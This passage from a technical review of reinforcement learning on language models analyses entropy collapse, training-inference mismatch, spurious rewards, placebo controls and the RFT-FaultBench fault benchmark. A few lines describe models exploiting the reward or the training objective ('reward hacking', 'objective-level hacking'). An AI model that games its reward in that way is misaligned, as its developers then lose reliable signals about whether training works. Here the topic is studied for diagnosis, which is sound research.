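A more direct test divided the prompts into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate model on each. Both task success and mutual information fell steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest. This shows that a model learns less from low-variance prompts, although it doesn't by itself show that they damage the model.

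The filter also depends on variance reflecting real differences in quality. When the researchers made FrozenLake's ice more slippery, so that chance decided more of the outcomes, filtering helped until about half of the movement was random, but the advantage disappeared at 80% or more. At that level, a prompt may have had high variance because some attempts got lucky.

The draft's comparison of filters on Sokoban is another reason for caution. A run counts as collapsed there if its success rate ever fell below 1%.

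| Prompts kept | Best success rate | Retrieval accuracy | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.17 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Highest variance, up to 90% of the total | 0.38 | 0.84 | No |
| Half with the highest variance | 0.44 | 0.89 | No |
| Half with the lowest variance | 0.29 | 0.47 | No |
| Variance at least 20% of the largest | 0.45 | 0.36 | No |
| Chosen by response length | 0.16 | 0.91 | Yes |

The most successful run had the lowest retrieval accuracy and the least successful had the highest, so retrieval accuracy can be misleading for an individual run. Training on the half of the prompts with the lowest variance also worked better than training on all of them, which is hard to explain if low-variance prompts cause the damage. The differences are so erratic that several repeats of each run would be needed to tell the filters apart.

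Wang and colleagues make a good case that template collapse happens and that entropy doesn't detect it. Their evidence that low reward variance causes it is suggestive, but their explanation through the KL and entropy terms is weak. They measured reasoning only on the training tasks, so we don't know whether template collapse spreads to ordinary questions. A team could check by applying the same retrieval test to a few hundred ordinary questions. If the trained model's answers are much harder to match to their questions than the original model's, its answers have become more generic.

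## How training runs collapse and what their logs reveal

Some failures are easier to see than template collapse, which leaves a model's writing fluent. In these, a model that has improved for hundreds of steps starts to write the same answer every time or fill its answers with stray characters, and its reward drops. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) saw this when they trained Qwen3 models to reason with tools. Learning was stable for a while and then failed catastrophically.

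A training run's log usually records the mean and spread of the reward, KL divergence, entropy, response length and gradient norm (the size of the gradient at each step). These metrics often show that a run has gone wrong, but they are much less reliable for identifying the cause.

### Entropy collapse

In entropy collapse, the policy settles on a few outputs. A language model gives each possible next token $v$ a score $z_v$ and converts the scores into probabilities $\pi(v)$. If a rollout contains token $a$ with advantage $A$, and we treat the scores as directly adjustable, a training step of size $\eta$ changes them by

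$$\Delta z_v=\eta A\,\big(\mathbf 1[v=a]-\pi(v)\big)$$

where $\mathbf 1[v=a]$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the others. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. A reward raises the first token's score by $0.1\eta A$ and the second's by $0.9\eta A$, but the first appears nine times as often. If both deserved the same reward, the effects would cancel on average. In a fairly competent model, however, the likely tokens also tend to be the better ones, so training makes them likelier still. Moving from 0.9 to 0.95 cuts the entropy from 0.33 to 0.20.

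In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that tokens with positive advantages contribute most to the fall in entropy, and that changing their weight in the loss can control entropy. Clipping also contributes to the fall, because it slows the rise in probability of rare but useful tokens. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 is no longer reinforced once it reaches 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1.

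As the policy narrows, the rollouts in each group become more alike and earn the same reward more often. Their advantages then fall to zero and learning stops. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The model stopped improving, though nothing crashed. The book is one practitioner's record of runs on one or a few GPUs. Its entropy graph interpolates between a few logged values, so it doesn't show exactly when the fall happened.

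### Entropy explosion

In entropy explosion, training makes unlikely tokens more probable until the text becomes unreadable. One cause is an entropy bonus that is too large. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, a bonus coefficient of 0.001 reduced entropy collapse, but 0.002 made entropy rise continuously late in training. Verma had similar trouble and concluded that no fixed bonus is stable, because the pressure towards collapse changes during a run. That conclusion is inconsistent with Verma's catalogue of failures, which recommends a bonus of 0.001 against entropy collapse.

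Jin and colleagues avoided the problem with an adaptive entropy bonus. The bonus applies only when entropy is below a target, and its coefficient grows while entropy stays low and shrinks otherwise. Entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target.

Explosion can also start without a bonus. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Next*, describe it in a model that processes text, images and sound as tokens, which they were training to answer questions about images:

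1. A very unlikely token gets into a rollout because of a numerical error.
2. The text that follows continues from this token and becomes unreliable too.
3. The rollout enters the training data, and the update makes the token more probable.
4. Later rollouts contain more such tokens, so entropy rises and the process repeats.

The third step is dangerous if the rollout happens to earn a positive advantage. By the formula above, the update then raises an unlikely token's score by almost the largest possible amount.

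### Why entropy is an unreliable guide

A fall in entropy doesn't by itself mean a run is failing. The table shows the correlations Jin and colleagues found between entropy and benchmark scores during training on mathematics alone.

| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.80 | −0.72 |
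| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.67 | −0.62 |

Lower entropy correlated with better programming scores, but on IFEval, which tests instruction following, it correlated with worse average accuracy and better pass@64. Jin and colleagues describe every correlation except programming as relatively weak, which doesn't fit the IFEval figures. Entropy and scores can both change because training continues, so these correlations don't show that low entropy helps or harms either ability.

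The run with the adaptive bonus gives better evidence, because it held entropy near its original level and its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising. It overtook the run without the bonus, which had levelled off early. A model therefore doesn't have to lose entropy to improve, and losing too much may hold it back. Low entropy also made the model overconfident. Training raised the probability of both correct and incorrect answers and narrowed the gap between them.

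Entropy closely tracked the variety of the model's answers, with an average correlation of 0.87, and Aphale and Liu had some success using it to choose a checkpoint before reinforcement learning. But it can't detect the template collapse that Wang and colleagues found.

### When two programs disagree about the same model

Most teams use one program to generate rollouts quickly and another to calculate gradients. Both load the same weights, but they can give the same token different probabilities. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch.

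Part of the cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it gets 100, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. The two programs add numbers in different orders, so small differences build up from layer to layer.

The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny difference can change which experts the model selects, which changes the rest of the calculation. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the disagreements in an ordinary model were tightly concentrated around zero. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were also small, but a few were very large. Large disagreements were more common when the programs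 chose different experts in more layers.

Teams can also deliberately create a mismatch to save money. Verma compressed the rollout model's weights to 4 bits, which didn't make the model faster, and the ratio between the two programs' probabilities fell outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 for 18.6% of tokens.

A few tokens may cause most of the harm. Xiao and colleagues found that some tokens had a probability above 0.4 in the sampling program but as low as 0.01 in the training program. For the other tokens in the same answer, the average difference was about 0.001. Averaging hides such an anomaly. If the ratio of training probability to sampling probability is $0.01/0.4=0.025$ for one token in a 1,000-token answer and 1 for the others, the geometric mean is 0.996, which looks normal.

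The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of its probability in the training program to its probability in the rollout program. This ratio is sometimes very large, so the exact correction can make the gradient very noisy. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that an upper bound on the gradient's error was more than twenty times as large with the exact correction as without it. Teams therefore usually cap the ratio, which reduces the noise but leaves some of the bias.

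### Removing the mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that mismatch can cause collapse. It compares the widely used rollout program vLLM with a new one, VeXact, whose probabilities match the training program's exactly because it uses the same model code and always adds numbers in the same order.

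The first experiments used REINFORCE with one update per batch and no clipping, so that few other mechanisms could hide the effect. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until about step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same model kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. An ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much more stable with VeXact.

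The next experiments used GRPO, which compares a token's current probability with its probability when the policy generated the batch. A team can recalculate that older probability in the training program or take it from the rollout program. The table shows the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Rollout program | Source of the older probability | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| VeXact | Both sources agree | Stays around 0.93 |
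| vLLM | Training program | Falls from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, partly recovers, then collapses to almost zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM | Rollout program | Falls to about 0.4 without a comparable spike in the loss |

When the training program recalculated the probabilities, KL divergence stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling. This KL measured the divergence between the current policy and the one that generated the batch, not the distance from the original model. A run can therefore deteriorate while a commonly logged KL measure looks healthy. The mismatch had biased the updates in different directions for tokens with positive and negative advantages, and the average KL didn't show this bias.

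Taking the probabilities from the rollout program didn't solve the problem either. The optimiser still improved the model as the training program calculated it, and some of those improvements didn't carry over to the rollout program. In a small test, 17.3% of tokens became less probable despite a positive advantage or more probable despite a negative one, while none did with VeXact.

The difference between vLLM and VeXact persisted across three random seeds and in a Llama model. The experiments show that mismatch alone can cause a collapse, but they used only mathematics, so they don't show how many collapses it causes elsewhere.

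### Whether a lower learning rate fixes it

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that mismatch is a problem of optimisation as well as rounding. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, mismatch rose sharply at about step 300, just as accuracy collapsed. The gradient norm had also been rising. They expected the useful part of the gradient to shrink as the model learned, so they took the rising norm as a sign of growing noise. Cutting the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch low.

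Their theory explains why smaller steps could help. For a small learning rate $\eta$, expected progress is roughly proportional to $\eta$, while the harm from noise is proportional to $\eta^2$. Halving the learning rate therefore halves progress but cuts this harm to a quarter.

Training slowly from the start wastes time, so they looked for an early warning of collapse. Average response length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, long before the run collapsed. They also prove an upper limit on the error from mismatch, which grows with the square of the response length. Tripling the length raises that limit ninefold, though the actual error may grow less.

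The schedule starts halving the learning rate at about 1.8 times the step at which the jump occurs, and keeps halving it until it reaches a tenth of its original value. This stabilised both the 4-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one, and raised their best accuracy. On the smaller model, where the jump came at step 110, halving every 125 or 204 steps prevented collapse, but halving every 250 steps only delayed it.

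This is good evidence that a lower learning rate can rescue such runs. The factor of 1.8 is less certain because it comes from two models in the same family. Response length is also an ambiguous warning sign, because a model may write more when it learns to reason through harder problems. Both models collapsed without the schedule, so these runs don't show how often a jump in length would be a false alarm.

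### Where the explanations disagree

The two explanations are partly compatible. Rounding creates the initial mismatch, and training can then move the weights to a region where the same rounding errors have larger effects. VeXact removes the initial mismatch, and a lower learning rate slows the mismatch's growth. Running VeXact with the learning rate and other settings that made the Qwen3-4B model collapse would show how much the mismatch contributed to the collapse.

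Researchers disagree more sharply about whether importance sampling is enough. In the VeXact study, a run that capped each token's ratio and rejected answers with too much total mismatch closely matched the run with no mismatch. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that capping each token's ratio prevented collapse, but that most other versions of the correction eventually failed, some more severely than the uncorrected run. Xiao and colleagues found that the corrections delayed entropy explosion by only a few steps. They instead discarded any answer in which a token's probability differed too much between the two programs, or whose entropy was unusually high for its batch.

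The anomalous token in *LongCat-Next* suggests why correcting individual tokens might fail. Importance sampling would multiply that token's gradient by 0.025, so the token would have little effect. But the unreliable text after it could have ratios close to 1 and so receive nearly full weight. Discarding the whole answer removes that text too.

A third explanation is that the problem comes from the training objective. In *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and found that stronger clipping made mismatch grow faster. They argue that clipping removes some tokens from the objective in a biased way and the model learns to exploit that bias. Capped importance sampling slowed the growth but didn't stop it. Clipping whole answers instead of tokens avoided the abnormal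 growth, though that algorithm also differs in other ways.

Researchers also disagree about numerical precision. Earlier work recommended the 16-bit number format FP16, which rounds more finely than the usual BF16. Zhang, Li and colleagues saw a similar collapse with both formats, so finer rounding alone doesn't reliably prevent collapse.

### What the patterns in a log suggest

Verma's catalogue lists failures and the patterns that preceded them. The step ranges come from a few runs and depend on the model, task and learning rate, so they are examples rather than general rules.

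| Failure | Pattern in the log | Typical steps |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | Entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05, reward spread falls to zero, and KL spikes | 20–50 |
| Uniform groups | Reward spread falls to zero while the mean stays above zero, and the gradient norm drops sharply | 30–80 |
| Repetition that exploits the reward | Reward is flat or rising, KL rises, and a separate judge's scores fall | 50–150 |
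| Late collapse | About 80 healthy steps, then sudden failure after entropy has fallen at a constant learning rate | 80–200 |
| Excessive length | Median length rises while correctness levels off | 100–200 |
| Drift from the original model | Reward rises, KL keeps growing, and scores on separate tests fall | 100–300 |
| Expert-routing mismatch | Probability ratios become extreme, most tokens hit the clipping limit, and gradients spike | Under 50 |

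Verma says most failures show up in the log 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly drops, and suggests intervening if entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps or KL exceeds about 0.5. These limits don't transfer easily. The search model, for example, began at an entropy of 0.188, less than half the catalogue's usual 0.4. A team can set better limits from earlier healthy runs of the same model and task.

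Damage is most easily mistaken for a weak reward when reward spread falls. If the problems are too hard, spread within groups is low from the first step, while entropy may hardly change. In entropy collapse, the groups start out varied, entropy falls, and the spread then disappears. Timing therefore helps distinguish the two, although a run can suffer from both. The team also needs to calculate the spread within each group, because the spread across the whole batch can be large even when every group is uniform. The advantage collapse rate used by He and colleagues is a similar within-group measure.

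Gradient norm usually falls when most groups become uniform, because little reward signal remains. In entropy explosion, however, Xiao and colleagues saw gradient norm, entropy and mismatch rise together before the reward fell. Teams that log mismatch directly should record its largest values as well as its average, since a single token can matter.

Answer length can rise because the model is reasoning more, padding its answers, or failing to stop. Verma attributes some padding to a loss that averages over all tokens in a batch, which gives longer answers more weight. Reading a sample of the answers is the simplest way to tell these cases apart.

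Software faults can look like a damaged model or a weak reward. Verma describes a rollout program that wrote gibberish after its first weight update because it had loaded the new weights incorrectly. In another case, the program never received the new weights, so the reward stayed flat. To check for these faults, a team can load the saved model in a separate program and compare its answers with those from the training run.

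Some explanations in the catalogue are doubtful. Verma describes runs that ended in 256 tokens of garbage and blames the KL penalty, the only remaining influence once all advantages were zero. But that penalty pulls a policy towards the original model, so it shouldn't cause garbage by itself. In the similar run with random numbers, the answers had gone wrong before the advantages reached zero.

Averages can also hide problems in rare situations. Microsoft (2026) warns that tool-using models can become unstable in situations the original model rarely encountered, while overall entropy, reward and KL still look normal.

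### RFT-FaultBench

In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how well a program can diagnose faults from training records. They built a benchmark, RFT-FaultBench, by introducing 16 types of fault into reinforcement learning on an arithmetic-style task.

| Family | Types of fault |
|---|---|
| Reward | Inflated rewards, suppressed rewards, reward hacking |
| Generation | Empty answers, repetition, very short answers, very long answers |
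| Optimisation | KL explosion, updates that almost stop, entropy collapse |
| Credit assignment | Wrong value estimates, unstable advantages, misattributed delayed rewards |
| Tools and environment | Failed tool calls, corrupted observations, episodes that end wrongly |

The benchmark contains 779 runs. Of these, 320 have obvious faults, 448 have subtler ones, and only 11 are healthy. The researchers introduced faults during training and varied their strength and timing. Some faults appeared intermittently, grew gradually or started late. The researchers then used a program to check each run for the expected symptoms and kept only the runs that showed them.

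Zhang, Jia and colleagues' diagnostic system learns what healthy runs look like and measures how far a new run departs from that pattern in reward, KL, entropy, returns and generated text. It identifies the fault from how these signals change over time. The table shows its main results. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of faults found). The F1 for fault types is the average over all 16 types.

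| Task | Easy faults | Hard faults |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a fault: precision | 99.60% | 99.62% |
| Detecting a fault: recall | 78.75% | 58.71% |
| Detecting a fault: F1 | 87.96% | 73.88% |
| Identifying its type: F1 | 85.51% | 42.16% |

The detection scores are inflated because almost every run in the benchmark is faulty. A detector that raised an alarm for every run would have an F1 of 98.3% on the easy set, since it would find all 320 faults and raise only 11 false alarms. The high precision is uninformative for the same reason. The published rates imply that the system found 252 of the 320 easy faults and wrongly flagged one of the 11 healthy runs. That is a false alarm rate of 9%, but with so few healthy runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 40%.

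This matters when most runs are healthy. Suppose a team has 100 runs, of which 10 have subtle faults. At a recall of 58.71% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, the system would catch about six faults and wrongly flag about eight healthy runs, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

The results on fault types are more informative. Random guessing among 16 types would be right about 6% of the time, so an F1 of 42.16% on hard faults shows that the training records contain clues about the cause. But a team that acted on these diagnoses would often apply the wrong remedy. Runs in which updates almost stopped looked relatively similar to runs with entropy collapse in reward, KL, entropy and length, although a nearly frozen model has barely changed and a collapsed one has lost much of the variety in its outputs.

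Without healthy runs for comparison, the system found only 11.87% of the easy faults and 1.12% of the hard ones. A declining entropy curve, for example, may be normal for one task but a sign of trouble in another. A team that has never completed a healthy run with the same setup will find its log much harder to interpret.

Credit assignment faults were the hardest to detect in the easy set, with an F1 of 53.17%. Surprisingly, the subtler versions in the hard set scored higher, at 70.82%, perhaps partly because the hard runs were longer, averaging about 36 steps compared with about 20 for the easy ones. Both are too short to reproduce many of the late failures in Verma's catalogue.

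Zhang, Jia and colleagues also asked a language model to repair faulty runs by changing their settings. The changes made the run less abnormal in 46.25% of cases, but the median run became 5.84% more abnormal. Repairs succeeded most often for tool and environment faults (73.33%) and least often for optimisation and credit-assignment faults (26.67% each).

Real failures may be harder to diagnose than the faults injected in RFT-FaultBench. Each injected fault has a known cause and produced its expected symptoms, while a real run may have several faults at once or one that the benchmark doesn't include. The results therefore support using logs to find suspicious runs and suggest possible causes, but not to establish the cause without further tests.

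### Why these logs miss damage to other answers

The usual log covers only the policy's behaviour on the target task. If a team trains on mathematics, the reward, entropy, KL and response length all come from mathematics rollouts. Two models could behave identically on those prompts while one answers everyday questions coherently and the other rambles. Their logs would be the same, and more detailed statistics from the same rollouts wouldn't distinguish them.

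Gradient norm also doesn't show whether an update will harm other answers. It measures only the size of the gradient, and even a small update can do harm if it moves the weights in a direction those answers are sensitive to.

Jin and colleagues found that changes spread to other prompts, but by different amounts. While training a model on mathematics, they measured its entropy on the text of prompts from AIME 2024 and IFEval. Entropy fell on both, but more on the mathematics prompts from AIME. Judging by the mathematics log alone would therefore have overstated the drop on IFEval, and even an accurate measurement of that drop wouldn't have shown whether the answers were worse.

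Signs of collapse in a training log don't prove general damage either, because a model might repeat itself on every mathematics problem and still answer ordinary questions well. To check for general damage, the team has to test saved checkpoints on questions outside the target task. If the team also logged entropy, response length and drift on a fixed set of those questions, it could see when the model's behaviour on them began to change and which checkpoints to test first.

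## Experiments that separate degradation from a weak reward signal

A training log covers only the target task, so it isn't enough to explain why a run had poor results. The team also needs to test whether the model improved on new problems from that task, using a checker the team trusts, and whether the model still answers ordinary questions as well as the original did. Together, these two tests have four possible results.

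| | General question answering intact | General question answering worse |
|---|---|---|
| Target task learned | The run probably worked | Training damaged the model, although the reward was informative |
| Target task not learned | The reward was probably weak | Damage, a weak reward that led to damage, or two separate faults |

If the model learned the task but answers other questions worse, a weak reward doesn't explain the damage. The team still has to test whether ordinary drift, a reward that favoured bad habits, or unstable updates caused it. If performance changed on neither the task nor other questions, the reward was probably weak, but a tiny learning rate or a rollout program that never loaded the new weights would produce the same result.

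The hardest case to diagnose is a model that failed to learn and also got worse. The degradation may have come first and stopped the learning, as when entropy collapse makes all the rollouts in a group alike. Or the reward signal may have been weak from the start, and noisy updates degraded the model.

### Seven experiments in order of cost

The table shows the expected result of each experiment after a run that failed to learn its target task. "Damage only" means the reward was informative but the damage prevented or undid the learning. A placebo reward does not depend on the quality of the answer.

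| Experiment | Damage only | Weak signal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the original model in the same way | It does better on general questions | It does equally well | It does better on general questions |
| Test saved checkpoints | General scores fall, and target scores may rise first | Both stay flat | General scores fall, and target scores never rise |
| Repeat the run with a placebo reward | The real reward does better on the target task, at least early on | The two runs look alike, and general scores hold | The two runs look alike on the target task, and general scores fall in both |
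| Repeat it with only the KL, entropy and weight-decay terms | General scores fall only if these terms did the damage | General scores hold | General scores fall if these terms did the damage, and hold if noisy rewards did |
| Train on an easy task with a reliable reward | The model may learn it at first, and general scores fall if the settings are at fault | The model learns it, and general scores hold | The model learns it, and general scores fall if the settings are at fault |
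| Train the degraded checkpoint on that easy task | It learns more slowly than the original if the damage affected learning | It learns as fast as the original | It learns more slowly if the damage affected learning |
| Vary learning rate and reward density separately | A lower rate protects general answers | A denser reward improves the target score | Each change helps with a different problem, or a denser reward helps with both |

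The first two experiments need no new training. Running the original model through the same evaluation, with the paired test on each question, shows whether there is any damage to explain, but not whether the reward was weak.

Comparing the general scores of saved checkpoints with the share of mixed groups in the log shows whether the damage or the shortage of reward signal came first.

The other five experiments need new runs, but most can stop at the step where the damage was clear in the original run. The placebo run needs the most care because a reward with no information can still change a model a great deal.

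### Random rewards that improved a model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems for 300 steps, using several replacements for the true reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
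| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer that the original model favoured | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Only 7.7 points of the 29.1-point gain with the true reward depended on knowing which answers were correct. A team that ran only the coin-toss version, without this comparison, might have concluded that its reward was excellent.

The gains rarely appeared in other model families. Llama and OLMo models improved little with random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse. *Checking the Checkers* also covers two experiments in which the reward was, on average, unrelated to correctness, and the model learned nothing. Rad and colleagues used a coding checker at $J=0$, and Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for half of the questions.

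### Why a random reward might help

If a reward is independent of the response, every rollout's expected advantage is zero, and so is the expected policy gradient at the start of a batch. The individual advantages still aren't zero, so nearly every group changes the weights. Researchers disagree about why these updates would improve a model.

#### Clipping

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which can strengthen behaviour the model already favours. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

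This shift can explain only part of the gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, a model that always used code would have scored 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. The random reward produced a gain almost twice as large.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the clipping explanation. They calculate limits on the bias from clipping and conclude that this bias isn't a meaningful learning signal. They argue that clipping makes the policy more confident, but that greater confidence doesn't by itself improve accuracy.

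#### Contamination

Another explanation is that Qwen saw the MATH-500 problems in pretraining and the random reward helped it recall the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this by training the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Accuracy rose steadily with correct rewards, but training was unstable with random rewards and performance collapsed with inverted rewards.

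Results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, also suggest contamination. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, the rewards other than the true one changed Qwen's AIME 2025 score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, whereas the random reward added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. Contamination therefore probably explains some of the gain on older tests, but it can't explain every case, because random rewards have also improved other models on newly generated problems.

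#### Model strength

Chen and colleagues found that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models too. They argue that stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for the reward to reinforce by chance. But a fair coin also gives about half of a strong model's correct answers a reward of 0. The argument can explain why random rewards might harm a strong model less, but it is a weaker explanation of why the model would improve.

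Mao, Yu and colleagues (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026) tested whether rollout quality alone could explain the gains. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after the developers had begun training it on selected, task-focused data. They trained both on the same rollouts with the same random rewards, 16 times for each combination.

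| Source of rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before (%) | Best run after (%) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 80.0 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 57.0 | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of rollouts, so the gain depends partly on the model itself. The evidence is weaker for the earlier checkpoint's rollouts, because one run gained 66.5 points and the other 15 gained less than half a point on average.

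Mao and colleagues also trained a later OLMo checkpoint on prompts whose questions were random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they randomized the whole prompt, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction indicates what sort of text to write, and training can strengthen that behaviour even when there is no problem to solve.

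Mao and colleagues propose that random rewards can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't yet use reliably. This explanation fits their results better than contamination or rollout quality does. It doesn't identify the mechanism, and they accept that the model may only be learning a better way to produce answers it could already find.

### Designing a placebo control

Mao and colleagues prove that a reward drawn independently of the input, the response and the training history carries no information about correctness. Training on such a placebo reward can still change a model's performance. Across 12 checkpoints from the later stage of OLMo's training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. A team should therefore compare the model trained on the real reward with one trained on the placebo, and both with the original model.

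Rewarding answers by coin toss is often a poor control because it produces far more updates than the real reward. If a model succeeds 2% of the time on every problem, only 15% of groups of eight answers have mixed rewards, compared with 99% under the coin toss. A coin-toss run could therefore damage the model much more than the real run did.

Shuffling the real rewards within each group avoids this problem. Suppose one rollout out of eight succeeds. It would normally have an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. Shuffling keeps these eight numbers but gives +2.65 to a rollout chosen at random. Each group keeps the same spread of advantages, but the reward no longer indicates which rollout was better. The checker still influences which prompts produce updates, so shuffling is a slightly less pure placebo than the coin.

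A single placebo run can be misleading. At the checkpoint where random rewards helped most, four of eight runs reached 59.0% to 77.5%, while the other four must have averaged close to the starting accuracy of 13.5%. A team that ran one seed would have had an even chance of either result. Teams should therefore run both the real reward and the placebo with several seeds each and compare the averages.

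If the model belongs to the Qwen family, the team should also test the new reward on another family before crediting it with an improvement. Trying better prompts on the original model takes less compute. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was so sensitive to its prompt that even irrelevant text sometimes raised its starting score considerably, so a better prompt alone may produce some of the apparent gain from training.

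These studies tested mathematics, programming and questions about invented facts. They don't show how a placebo reward affects ordinary answers, so a team has to include general questions in its own comparison. If general scores fall equally with real and shuffled rewards, the damage doesn't depend on which answers are rewarded. If they fall only with the real reward, the damage probably comes from learning the task or exploiting the checker.

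### Removing the reward

In GRPO, a team can train on the other loss terms alone by giving every rollout a reward of 0, which makes every advantage zero. Shao and colleagues confirmed that a constant reward of 0 left their model unchanged. In PPO, the team has to set the advantages to zero directly.

If general scores fall in both this run and the shuffled one, the other terms are enough to cause damage. If they fall only in the shuffled run, noisy advantages are the more likely cause.

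The result is approximate. This run can miss harm that arises when the KL penalty interacts with other updates, and it can exaggerate the effect of an entropy bonus because no reward gradient counteracts it.

### An easy task with a reliable reward

A run on an easy task tests the rest of the training setup. The team keeps the model, optimiser, learning rate and other settings, but replaces the target task with one that the model already solves about half the time and that a program can check exactly, such as newly generated arithmetic. Almost every group of eight should then have mixed rewards, which the team should confirm by counting.

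If the model can't learn even this task, the original reward isn't the only problem. The learning rate may be too low, the code may have a bug, or the rollout and training programs may give different results, which the zero-mismatch experiment can test. If the model does learn, it should also beat a placebo run on the same task, since a Qwen model might improve at arithmetic even without a useful reward.

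A fall in this run's general scores suggests that the settings are too aggressive, though the new task could be causing its own interference. Stable scores are only partial evidence that the settings are safe, because a familiar task requires less change to the model than a difficult one.

The team can then train the degraded checkpoint on the same easy task. If it learns more slowly than the original or levels off lower, the damage has affected its ability to learn. The team can't determine this from starting accuracy alone. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of arithmetic problems. With correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%.

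For a fair comparison, both runs should start with a fresh optimiser and no KL penalty. A penalty towards the original model would pull the degraded checkpoint back towards it, which could look like learning. The team should also compare the number of mixed groups in each run. If the degraded checkpoint produces few of them, it may be learning slowly only because its rollouts have become too similar, and sampling at a higher temperature might help.

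### Learning rate and reward density

Teams often lower the learning rate and improve the reward at the same time. If the next run works, they can't tell which change mattered. They can find out with four runs, one for each combination of high or low learning rate and sparse or dense reward.

Reward density here means the share of groups with mixed rewards. Sampling more rollouts per problem raises it without changing the training problems. At a success rate of 2%, going from 8 to 64 rollouts raises the share from 15% to 73%, but sampling takes eight times as much compute. Adding easier problems takes less compute, but the model then also learns from different problems.

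A lower learning rate also slows useful learning, so it can appear to protect a model that has only trained less. One solution is to cut the rate to a quarter and train for four times as many steps. The weights then move about as far as before if the updates point in a consistent direction, but typically only $\tfrac14\times\sqrt4=\tfrac12$ as far if the updates are random. A large improvement in general scores would therefore suggest that noise caused much of the damage. If the scores fall as far as before, that would suggest a consistent push from the reward or another term.

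### Comparing forgetting among runs that learned

A model that learned nothing has often forgotten little, which can make a poor training method look safe. To avoid this, Kumar and colleagues include a run in their main comparison of forgetting only if its gain on the target task was at least 80% of the median gain among their standard reinforcement learning methods on that task.

For example, the median gain on visual puzzles was 62.2 points for the 2-billion-parameter model, so a run had to gain at least 49.8 points to be included in the main comparison. One method, which penalises changes to the weights, seemed to preserve the model's ability to count objects. But it gained only 39.0 points on the puzzles, 63% of the median, so Kumar and colleagues left it out. It may have preserved counting mainly by preventing the model from learning.

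The rule uses only target accuracy, so researchers can't use it to drop a run because its forgetting score is inconvenient. However, if every run fails, runs that learned nothing can still qualify. For example, if the median gain is one point, a gain of 0.8 qualifies. Also requiring a clear advantage over the placebo would fix this. Qualifying runs can still differ a lot in how much they learned, so comparing checkpoints with equal target gains is more precise.

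A team should still report the runs that the rule excludes, because a run that learned nothing and lost general abilities is the kind the team needs to diagnose. The rule also does not apply to placebo runs, which measure what happens without useful feedback.

### Attributing a change to training pressures

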